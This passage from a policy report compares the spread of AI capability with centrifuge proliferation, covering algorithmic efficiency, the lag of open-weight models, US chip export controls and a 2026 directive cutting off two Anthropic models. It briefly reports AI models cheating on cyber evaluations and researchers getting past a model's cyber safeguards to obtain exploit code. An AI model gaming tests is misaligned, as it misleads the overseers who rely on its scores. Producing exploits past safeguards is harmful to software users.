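where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. They fitted these values to 1,324 test results and then related capability to training compute, F:

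C = k ln F + b.

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from comparing larger and smaller models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in the same generation share algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute requirement falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k). With Δb at 0.297 and k at 0.168, the requirement falls by a factor of about 6 a year.

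The answer depends heavily on k. Two of the Llama generations imply a 4- or 5-fold fall per year, but the third implies a 20-fold fall, and the full range of uncertainty is 1 to 50. Three model families from one company are weak evidence for a claim about the whole field.

Ho and colleagues also tried a more direct method. They sorted models into narrow, overlapping bands of capability and looked in each for models trained with less compute than any earlier one. The median fall in compute was about 10 times a year, but results for individual bands ranged from 2 to 400 times, and no band contained more than 12 models. They trust this method less than their main one, with good reason, since differences between developers can distort its results. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If algorithms improved fivefold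 every month, the compute requirement would fall by a factor of 244 million in a year. More likely, the two developers differed in how well they used their compute.

The same data allow a rough estimate of the performance effect. With training compute held constant, better algorithms raise capability by about 0.3 units a year. The best models have been gaining 0.55 units a year because their developers have also been using more compute. A developer that never increased its compute would keep improving but fall another five or six months behind the leaders each year.

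Reviews of this research give widely varying figures. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of 3, 3.5 and 10 times a year, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of 3 to 60.

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. The figure of 3 covers only initial training, while those of 3.5 and 10 cover the whole process of making a model. This difference matters more than it used to. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, including letting a model use more compute to produce an answer. A follower can use the same techniques to make up for a smaller training run, although each answer then costs more. Compute figures for models released since 2024 are also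 uncertain.

All of these estimates understate what it takes to develop a model from scratch, because they leave out failed and preliminary experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A follower that had to repeat every experiment would need about ten times as much compute as the final run. A follower that learned the method from a published paper or a former employee could skip most of the experiments. The 1964 centrifuge forecasts also distinguished between developing the technology from scratch and learning the method from others.

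### Gains that depend on scale

Hans Gundlach and co-authors took a more experimental approach in *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (2025). They retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the differences to the amounts of compute that leading developers use. By Tadepalli's account, they explained a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations whose benefit depends on the scale of training multiplied efficiency by 2,700, and all the others by about 2.6. Cunningham and colleagues put the resulting efficiency gains at 2.5 times a year for the largest training runs and 1.5 times a year for small ones.

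This could slow small actors in two ways. First, they would gain less from each new algorithm than large developers do. Over four years, progress of 2.5 times a year is equivalent to a 39-fold increase in compute, while progress of 1.5 times a year is equivalent to only a fivefold increase. Second, the compute needed for a fixed capability would fall more and more slowly, because each further innovation would apply to a smaller training run. If it fell by a factor of 2.5 a year until it had dropped tenfold, and by a factor of 1.5 a year after that, the first tenfold drop would take two and a half years and the second nearly six.

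The finding covers initial training up to 2023, so it may not hold for newer techniques. Ho and colleagues assumed instead that algorithms improve at the same rate at every scale, but had too little data to check this. If Gundlach is right, estimates based on the largest models are a poor guide to what a small group will be able to train.

### How long a hundredfold fall would take

Consider a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a developer needs about 32,000 chips for three months. At 10²⁴ FLOP, it would need about 320, few enough for many companies and universities to rent. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, reaching that point takes

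ln(100) / ln(r) years.

| Source of the rate | Fall in compute per year | Time from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, small training runs | 1.5 times | 11.4 years |
| Gundlach, largest training runs | 2.5 times | 5.0 years |
| Barnett, low end of the range | 3 times | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, main estimate | 6 times | 2.6 years |
| Ho and colleagues, direct comparisons | 10 times | 2.0 years |
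| Barnett, high end of the range | 60 times | 1.1 years |

Cheaper chips would bring the cost down sooner than the table shows. If computing power per dollar keeps doubling every two years, a hundredfold fall in cost would take 3.2 years instead of 4.2 at the rate of 3 times a year, and 1.7 years instead of 2 at the rate of 10 times a year.

A government that sets a limit on training compute, as Barnett proposes, would have to keep lowering it to keep the same capability out of reach. If the compute needed for that capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, the government could review the limit every year or two, but if it falls by a factor of 60, the limit would be badly out of date within months. The evidence does not yet show which rate is closer to the true one.

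### How far open-weight models are behind

The capability lag can be measured without estimating how much compute anyone used. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines many tests into a single score for each model. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

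This method favors the open-weight models. Epoch AI refitted the scores many times on resampled test results and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the refits. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. By this stricter test, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, was about five months behind at release. It scored 151.6, which beat the 150.0 of GPT-5 from August 2025 but not the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro from November.

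The gap in scores also suggests a lag of more than four months. Open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 points, and the best closed models had taken about seven months to gain that much, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. Six months is therefore probably a better estimate than four of how long a follower takes to catch up fully.

Cyber capability deserves separate attention because attackers can use it directly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On short, narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. On longer exercises in simulated networks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, which was seven months old. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models.

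CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model in this field at its release, but rated it well below the best closed American models. The two institutes reached a similar conclusion about Moonshot's Kimi K3 in a preliminary joint test, which AISI published. Epoch AI's page of collected findings, *Open-weight models*, reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in cyber capability.

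| What the testers compared | Published | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, AISI, from outside data | December 2025 | 4 to 8 months |
| General capability, Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Cyber capability, AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, Epoch AI | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cyber capability, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

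The results are fairly consistent but show no clear trend. AISI found that the gap in cyber capability had narrowed, while Epoch AI found that the gap in general capability had widened slightly.

### What the measured lags miss

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate of the lag may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see in advance, which suggests that their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. The leading companies also hold back some of their best models for safety or commercial reasons. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a lag counted from the release date is three months too short.

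A sudden jump at the frontier also takes time to show up in the measured lag. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of its largest gains ever in cyber capability, from the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 matched a February model with a lag of four months, but that figure doesn't show how long followers will need to match the April models.

Closed models' test scores can also be misleading. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. If closed and open-weight models cheat to different degrees, the measured lag will be too long or too short.

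Some followers may also be relying on the leaders' work. Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, lets a developer acquire abilities without discovering how to produce them, and companies dispute how common it is. Epoch AI's data suggest that algorithmic progress alone cannot easily explain the short lag. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and GPT-5 about 11 times as much. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only slightly lower, 148.2 against 150.0. If the compute requirement falls by 10 times a year, an 11-fold reduction should take nearly 13 months, and even at 60 times a year it should take seven.

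Distillation and tuning to public tests are two possible explanations. Epoch AI also calls its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative, so the real difference may be smaller. Leaders could lengthen the lag by restricting access to their models if followers depend on distillation, but this would achieve little if followers have good algorithms of their own.

The lag is also weak evidence of what a small group could train for itself. The developers of open-weight models are mostly well-funded companies, and they have been using more compute. Training Kimi K2.5 took about seven times as much compute as training the largest Llama 2 model, which Meta released in July 2023. A small group would more likely download a finished model, and it may not need much equipment to run one. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within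 a year.

### Months for AI, decades for centrifuges

Centrifuges spread far more slowly. Pakistan made weapons-grade uranium in quantity only about 25 years after the United States released Zippe's reports, and Iran tested its first complete cascade more than 45 years after their release. The fall in cost that American analysts forecast in 1960 was also smaller, equivalent to a factor of about 1.7 a year over three years, and it was a single drop rather than a continuing trend.

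This comparison exaggerates the technical difference between the two fields. Kemp found that developing a working centrifuge took two years on average, which suggests that much of the delay came from how few governments wanted a bomb. In AI, many rich companies are trying to catch up at the same time, so they would probably close a gap faster than a handful of secretive governments even if the two technologies were equally hard to develop.

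A more basic difference is how the technology reaches new users. Each country that wanted centrifuges had to make its own plant work, but once one AI developer publishes its model's weights, everyone else can skip the training. A six-month lag is the time until the first open-weight release, after which most users face little further delay.

A bomb, by contrast, needs about as much uranium-235 today as it did in 1960, so an old centrifuge design is still good enough. In the terms of Pilz and colleagues, building a bomb is a task with a ceiling. Even the best centrifuges cannot make another country's bomb less dangerous.

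AI has no single target of this kind. Where models compete directly, as in financial trading, a six-month-old capability may be worth little because rivals have moved on. In cyber security, Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their stronger models to find and fix weaknesses before weaker models can exploit them. The lag is then the time defenders have to act, and they need to use it quickly. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each before users had received the updates.

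Biology may be closer to the nuclear case. Pilz and colleagues warn that attackers could have such a large advantage there that even a much better model would not protect people from someone using an older one. A model that could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen would remain dangerous even as newer models improved, and training another like it would keep getting cheaper.

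## Export controls on AI chips and models

Since October 2022 the United States has used export control lists to slow China's AI developers. The lists cover the advanced chips that train and run AI models, the memory those chips need and the machines that make both. American officials have also tried twice to apply export law to the models themselves. They never enforced the first measure and withdrew the second after 18 days.

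### Performance thresholds and the chips designed around them

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export licensing office of the US Commerce Department, announced a rule to limit China's ability to buy and make high-end chips, as *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023) records. A chip needed a licence if it reached two thresholds. The first was for total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly

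TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers used.

The first threshold was 4,800, and the second was a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. The transfer rate matters because thousands of chips must constantly share their results during training.

The A100, a chip from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, reached the rule's thresholds for both calculation speed and the rate of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged only 400 gigabytes a second. Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) notes that Nvidia and Intel released cut-down chips within months of the rule. The US Bureau of Industry and Security later said that the original controls had left China with chips that could train models nearly as well as the best ones, according to CSIS's *Insight into the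 U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the data exchange threshold and added a measure called performance density, TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could have assembled the same computing power from more, smaller chips. According to TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, the new rule covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, at least 2,400 with a density of 1.6 or more, or at least 1,600 with a density of 3.2 or more. The A800 and its successor, the H800, now needed licences.

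Rhodium Group took the revision as a signal that chip companies should not design for the Chinese market, because later rules would restrict those chips too. Nvidia nevertheless designed the H20, which had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, just inside the limits. A Chinese developer needed nearly seven H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H100, Nvidia's leading chip when the rule came out. That is a much heavier penalty than the nuclear lists imposed on a buyer who settled for slightly weaker steel. But the threshold hampered training much more than use, because the H20 had faster memory than the H100, and memory speed often matters more than arithmetic when a trained model is generating answers.

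In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that its H20 chip needed an export licence too. BIS can impose such a requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, and it uses these letters increasingly often, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

### Chipmaking tools, memory and other countries

A country that cannot buy chips can try to make them, so the 2022 rule also covered the tools for making advanced chips. BIS tightened those restrictions in October 2023. In December 2024 it issued *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, which extended American export controls to more goods that foreign companies make with American technology. That month it also added high-bandwidth memory to the list of controlled goods. This memory consists of stacks of chips that sit beside the processor and supply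 it with data.

Nuclear exporters also extended their controls from machines to parts and tools, but they did not add machine tools until 18 years after their first control list. The United States controlled chips and chipmaking tools from the start.

| Date | What the United States added | Closest nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | AI chips above a threshold, and tools for making advanced chips | Complete centrifuges (1978) and machine tools (1992) |
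| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory | Rotor tubes, bearings and other separate parts (1984) |
| January 2025 | Weights of some advanced models (never enforced) | Technical drawings and data (1978) |
| November 2026 | Data centres that serve Chinese companies | Catch-all rules on end use (2004) |

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued a "diffusion rule" that tried to control where chips went worldwide by sorting countries into tiers with different licensing conditions. Chip companies and several American allies protested, much as members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group had objected in 2004 to a permanent division between countries with and without enrichment. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed most of it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule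 Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The administration also loosened the controls on China itself. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, JD Supra reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. BIS had presumed it would refuse such sales, but would now decide case by case on chips with a TPP below 21,000, more than four times the original threshold. The rule lists AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, as an example of a chip that qualifies, so officials evidently set the limit to include products already on sale.

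The conditions resemble those of a nuclear trigger list, which permits a sale on terms instead of banning it:

- China may receive at most half as many units of a chip as American customers do.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment.
- The exporter must list remote users from China, Russia and several other countries.
- The buyer must screen its own customers.

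After a sale, the chip controls rely heavily on certificates and the buyer's own screening, whereas the nuclear lists could rely on IAEA inspectors. The rule also kept the presumption that licences for Chinese companies' data centres abroad would be refused. A Chinese company could therefore get an H200 licence more easily for a site in China than for one in Malaysia.

### Remote access to data centres

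A developer can use rented chips in another country. For years the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) held that using software over the internet was not an export, and Chinese companies could legally rent computing power from foreign data centres full of American chips. This gap has no real nuclear equivalent, since countries secretly developing a bomb do not rent centrifuge time abroad.

BIS closed part of the gap on 19 November 2026. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule to stop companies from using third countries to get around the limits on shipments. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide computing power above an aggregate TPP of 12 million to companies from China or other countries under an American arms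 embargo. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The requirement also applies if an owner later starts serving such customers with chips bought for another purpose.

About 760 H200s have a combined TPP of 12 million. If each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, as in the earlier example, they could do about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three months. Training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which used an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would take them more than seven months. The threshold is therefore low enough to hinder the largest Chinese developers, but it will hinder them less each year unless BIS lowers it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 a year, then in about 3.4 years the same chips could take three months to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

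The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will divert them. American companies can still send chips to their own operations there if the exporter reports the shipment. The Khan network similarly had parts for Libya made in Malaysia, because controls on exports to Malaysia were less strict than those on exports to Libya. Like a nuclear catch-all control, the data centre rule depends on what the exporter knows, so both are weak against companies that avoid finding out.

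### Evidence that the chip controls had an effect

Nobody can observe how far Chinese developers would have got without the controls, so most of the evidence consists of estimates and statements by people with a stake in the answer.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, wrote soon after the October 2023 revision that 40,000 to 50,000 restricted chips were already in China. The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Even the low end of that range shows that the trade exists, but the range is too wide to give much indication of its size. The middle estimate would be enough for four training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once, at the 32,000 chips per run calculated earlier, but only if smugglers delivered the chips to a few developers who could connect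 them in large data centres.

The controls probably kept China short of computing power. In Epoch AI's 2025 count of AI supercomputers, the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power and China about 15%. The count covered only a minority of the world's systems. American companies also had more money to spend, so the controls cannot explain the whole difference.

Chinese developers have complained about the shortage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. This is a forecast about a rule that had just appeared,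 and companies that oppose a rule have reason to exaggerate its harm.

Even if the forecast is right, the controls would increase Moonshot's average lag by three months rather than six. Suppose each new model is five months behind the best one when it comes out. With six months between releases, the company's lag grows from five months to 11 before the next release and averages eight. With 12 months between releases, it grows from five months to 17 and averages 11. The increase would be larger if the shortage also made each model weaker.

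Critics of the controls argue that Chinese developers learned to use chips more efficiently because chips were scarce. They often cite DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024, which performed close to the best American models although DeepSeek trained it on only 2,048 chips. But those chips were H800s, which Nvidia had designed to stay below the 2022 export threshold for the speed of data transfer between chips. V3 is therefore as much evidence that the threshold was badly drawn as that scarcity improved efficiency. DeepSeek also published its methods, so its American rivals could use them on far more chips.

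The claim that controls encourage China to make its own chips is more convincing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 partly for this reason, although his company had lost billions of dollars in sales. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, January 2026) noted that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had said China was "rejecting" the H200. A country that turns down a better foreign chip is probably protecting its own industry. Governments that feared losing their supply of reactor fuel had the same reason to want their own enrichment plants.

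China had set out to become self-sufficient in chips years before the 2022 export controls, so the controls strengthened an existing policy. They also made that policy harder to carry out, because Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking tools. Four years is too short a time to tell which effect is larger.

### What chip lists do not cover

A developer with enough chips still has to know how to train a good model, and export law does little to control that knowledge. Kolja Brockmann explains why in a 2026 analysis for SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict. Export lists usually control software only if it is "specially designed or modified" for a listed item, and technology only if it is "required" for the item to reach its controlled performance. A basic machine-learning algorithm has so many uses that it would rarely meet either test. The law also generally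 exempts basic research and anything in the public domain.

Published training methods spread as freely as Zippe's centrifuge reports did. Know-how that companies keep secret can spread when staff change jobs, much as experienced German engineers passed centrifuge know-how to Iraq. The American "deemed export" rule treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, as Lawfare explains. But the rule applies only to technology that is already controlled.

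A company can distill a rival's model by training its own on a large number of the rival model's answers, without needing the rival's staff or files. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Both accusers compete with the companies they accused, and outsiders cannot check the account records. The number of exchanges also does not show how much the Chinese models improved as a result. But if distillation largely explains why Chinese models are only a short way behind the best ones, chip controls are restricting an input that matters less than access to rival models' answers.

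Open-weight models escape the lists altogether once their developers release them, because a download gives customs officers nothing to inspect.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the diffusion rule) introduced the first American export control on model weights. The control applied to "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", with a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

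The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less capable than the best open one. These exemptions made sense, because a licence cannot protect something that foreigners can already download. But they meant that each stronger open-weight release, in China or elsewhere, could exempt more closed models. Open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones, so the rule could have protected a given model's weights for only about that long. The government abandoned the rule before enforcing it, so nobody learned how well it would work.

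### The 2026 directive against Anthropic

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners, to help them find and fix software vulnerabilities. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one.

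On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could access either model, inside or outside the United States. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News as *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), called the directive the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models.

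The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June it let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, and the next day Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised to work with the government on security and future releases. The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but set no specific criteria for doing so.

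Anthropic disputed the danger from the start, saying in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities. It later found in tests, described in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce everything in the Amazon report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated. If Anthropic and the executives were right, the directive denied foreigners a capability that they could get from Moonshot, a Chinese company outside its reach.

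The legal basis was also weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the directive unprecedented in treating a model itself as an export and access to it as a transfer. Three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, held that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. American law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, but the directive did not name one. The law firm accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreigner.

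The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein suggests that a model's individual answers might count as technology if they help someone develop a controlled item. Harvard Law Review objects that the letter named the two models, not their answers. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed it and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

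The case showed that a government can cut off a model within hours if the model runs only on its developer's computers. No nuclear control has worked that fast on equipment that foreign countries already had. But the directive also cut off American users, including some who were using the models to defend computer systems. A company that could verify its customers' identities might avoid that problem, but it could not cut off copies of a model whose weights were public.

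### Why a list suits chips better than models

Advanced chips are in some ways easier to control through export restrictions than centrifuges were. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, and three companies supply most high-bandwidth memory. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A modern chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars and is impossible to hide. A dozen or so engineers could build a simple centrifuge in a year or two, but a group that size could not build a modern AI chip. Controls on chipmaking tools are therefore the strongest part of the American system, as long as the Netherlands, Japan and the other supplier countries keep cooperating.

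Finished chips are harder to control than centrifuge parts. Companies sell them by the million to ordinary businesses, they are small enough to smuggle, and customers can use them from another continent. An order for centrifuge parts can arouse suspicion because few people need them, whereas nearly every large company now has an honest reason to buy AI computing power. The nuclear export control lists also had the support of rival powers, including the Soviet Union, and were paired with inspections in the buyer's country. China, the target of the chip controls, has not agreed to inspections of its data centres.

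American policy has also been inconsistent. Within about a year of restricting the H20, the government was offering licences for the much stronger H200. A delay achieves little if the government that imposed it gives up the advantage for a fee, unless it had decided that the controls were doing more harm than good. Nuclear exporters also made exceptions for commercial or diplomatic reasons, most notably for India in 2008, but they had at least agreed on a fixed danger to prevent.

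AI models lack nearly all the features that made nuclear control lists useful. Copying a model costs almost nothing, transfers leave no cargo for customs officers to find, and a general-purpose model has no single use that marks it as dangerous. Brockmann notes that authorities have to detect illegal transfers through audits and digital forensics, which usually means after the transfer has happened. Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, quoted by the Cato Institute, argue that export law suits the transfer of fixed information between known parties, while a model produces new answers for anyone who asks.

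Brockmann therefore proposes narrow controls on AI. Governments could list specific sensitive systems, such as facial recognition, state which military uses require a licence, and extend military end-use controls to more high-risk buyers. Catch-all controls already cover models knowingly supplied for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. These measures could stop a company from selling a specialised system to a known weapons programme, but would do little to stop the programme from downloading a general model.

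Chip controls can still slow the training of the largest models if officials keep chipmaking tools scarce and lower the thresholds as algorithms improve. They are therefore more useful for preserving a lead than for permanently denying anyone a particular capability. Export controls on listed models could protect only weights that their owners still keep secret, and would restrain an owner who wanted to export the weights more than a thief who had already copied them.

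## Which nuclear responses fit AI, and where the comparison fails

Export controls on chips copy only one part of the system that governments built around uranium. Proposals to copy the rest, especially inspections, depend on comparing AI computing power to enriched uranium. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. She finds that some use that history to learn what will not work, which doesn't require the two technologies to be alike. Copying an inspection system requires much more similarity, because whatever made inspections work for uranium has to exist for AI too.

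### The case for comparing chips with uranium

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) compare AI chips to uranium in an appendix to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Enrichment plants turn uranium concentrate from mines into fuel or bomb material, much as developers use chips from factories to train models that may be safe or dangerous. Both supply chains are long and expensive, and governments could monitor each at several points. Sastry, Heim and colleagues concede that the match is inexact. A chip does the processing, so it is closer to a centrifuge than to uranium, and a data centre is closer to an enrichment plant.

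The paper mainly argues that computing power is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which outsiders can detect. Officials can count chips and measure their speed, and sellers can refuse to supply them, whereas published algorithms spread freely. Very few companies make chips. Some steps in chip production have only one manufacturer, while each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59.

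Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge limits to their comparison. Chips are not radioactive, so radiation detectors at borders cannot detect them. More seriously, nothing in nuclear history corresponds to the release of a model's weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can skip the expensive step of training the model, whereas a bomb design is not enough to make a bomb without producing the uranium.

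### The critics and the replies to them

Critics object first that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) points out that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI is useful in almost every industry. Controls on AI would therefore have to be more intrusive. Uranium in large quantities has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can watch the uranium without watching anybody who uses the electricity. A chip is a general-purpose tool, so an inspector has to learn what its user is doing to find out whether the use is forbidden. Whoever runs such an inspection system gains a great deal of power over everyone else.

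Defenders of computing controls reply that the controls can leave small users alone. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing, and few private individuals own enough chips to train a leading model. This answer is good as long as dangerous models need large clusters. If the required cluster shrinks, governments must either monitor many more people or let the control lapse.

AI Frontiers also argues that suppliers cannot withhold any AI input the way they can withhold enriched uranium, because smugglers already get advanced chips into China and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own. This overstates how well governments could withhold the means of making bomb material. Uranium ore is fairly common, and fourteen of Kemp's twenty countries developed a centrifuge without foreign help. Chipmaking is also harder to reproduce than a simple centrifuge. *AI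 and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) rejects most of the nuclear comparison but accepts it on control of inputs, noting that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of computing power.

A better argument in the AI Frontiers article is that if slightly outdated open-weight models are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, controls on the newest chips would not affect most consequential uses. Defenders of the controls can only partly answer this, by saying that the newest models may bring dangers that older ones do not and that a delay gives society time to prepare.

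Klyman and Piliero's main objection is that nuclear technology has a clear line between civil and military use and AI has none. The same model can help a chemist design a drug or a terrorist make a nerve agent. They are right about AI, but the nuclear line is less clear than they suggest. It separates reactors from enrichment, and a centrifuge plant can enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs. They also write that America's partners in nuclear energy agree not to enrich uranium, but only two of the 26 agreements in force meet the standard that includes this promise.

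Inspectors of a centrifuge plant have a great advantage because they can measure the share of uranium-235. Any country that claims to be making reactor fuel would have to explain a reading of 60%. No comparable measurement separates peaceful AI models from dangerous ones. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) warns that an "IAEA for AI" that did not solve this problem would copy the agency's form "without its epistemic foundation".

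The critics would rather borrow from other fields. AI Frontiers recommends standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Klyman and Piliero favour rules on behaviour, such as the 2015 promise by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks. They also suggest adapting the American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, so that states would announce large training runs in advance. These measures are sensible for ordinary products and rivalry between governments, but they offer little protection if a single secret project could do irreparable harm. People usually propose nuclear-style inspections to guard against that danger.

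### Secrecy about methods

Secrecy only modestly delayed the spread of centrifuges, and it worked best for practical know-how held by a few laboratories. Many more people know how to train AI models. Scher (2026) estimates in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the best AI models, and many of them change employers.

Rivals can also rediscover AI methods with little computing power. Scher cites an estimate that developers found about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. No known method could find every group working on that scale. The other half needed more computing power, and some innovations show their full benefit only in large training runs, so secrecy would protect those for longer.

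Historians of the Manhattan Project give little reason to rely on secrecy. Hatz reports Toby Ord's finding that Soviet spies defeated the project's security, from which he concludes that an AI project with equally strict rules would still have rivals close behind. Secrecy also makes inspection harder. A closed AI laboratory in a country that had agreed to limits would arouse suspicion, as secret centrifuge research in West Germany threatened to do in 1960.

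Secrecy about AI methods can protect the newest techniques for a while, but not those already published. Guarding a model's weights is more worthwhile, because a thief who copies them gets the finished product. According to Barnett, the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

### A regime for limiting AI training

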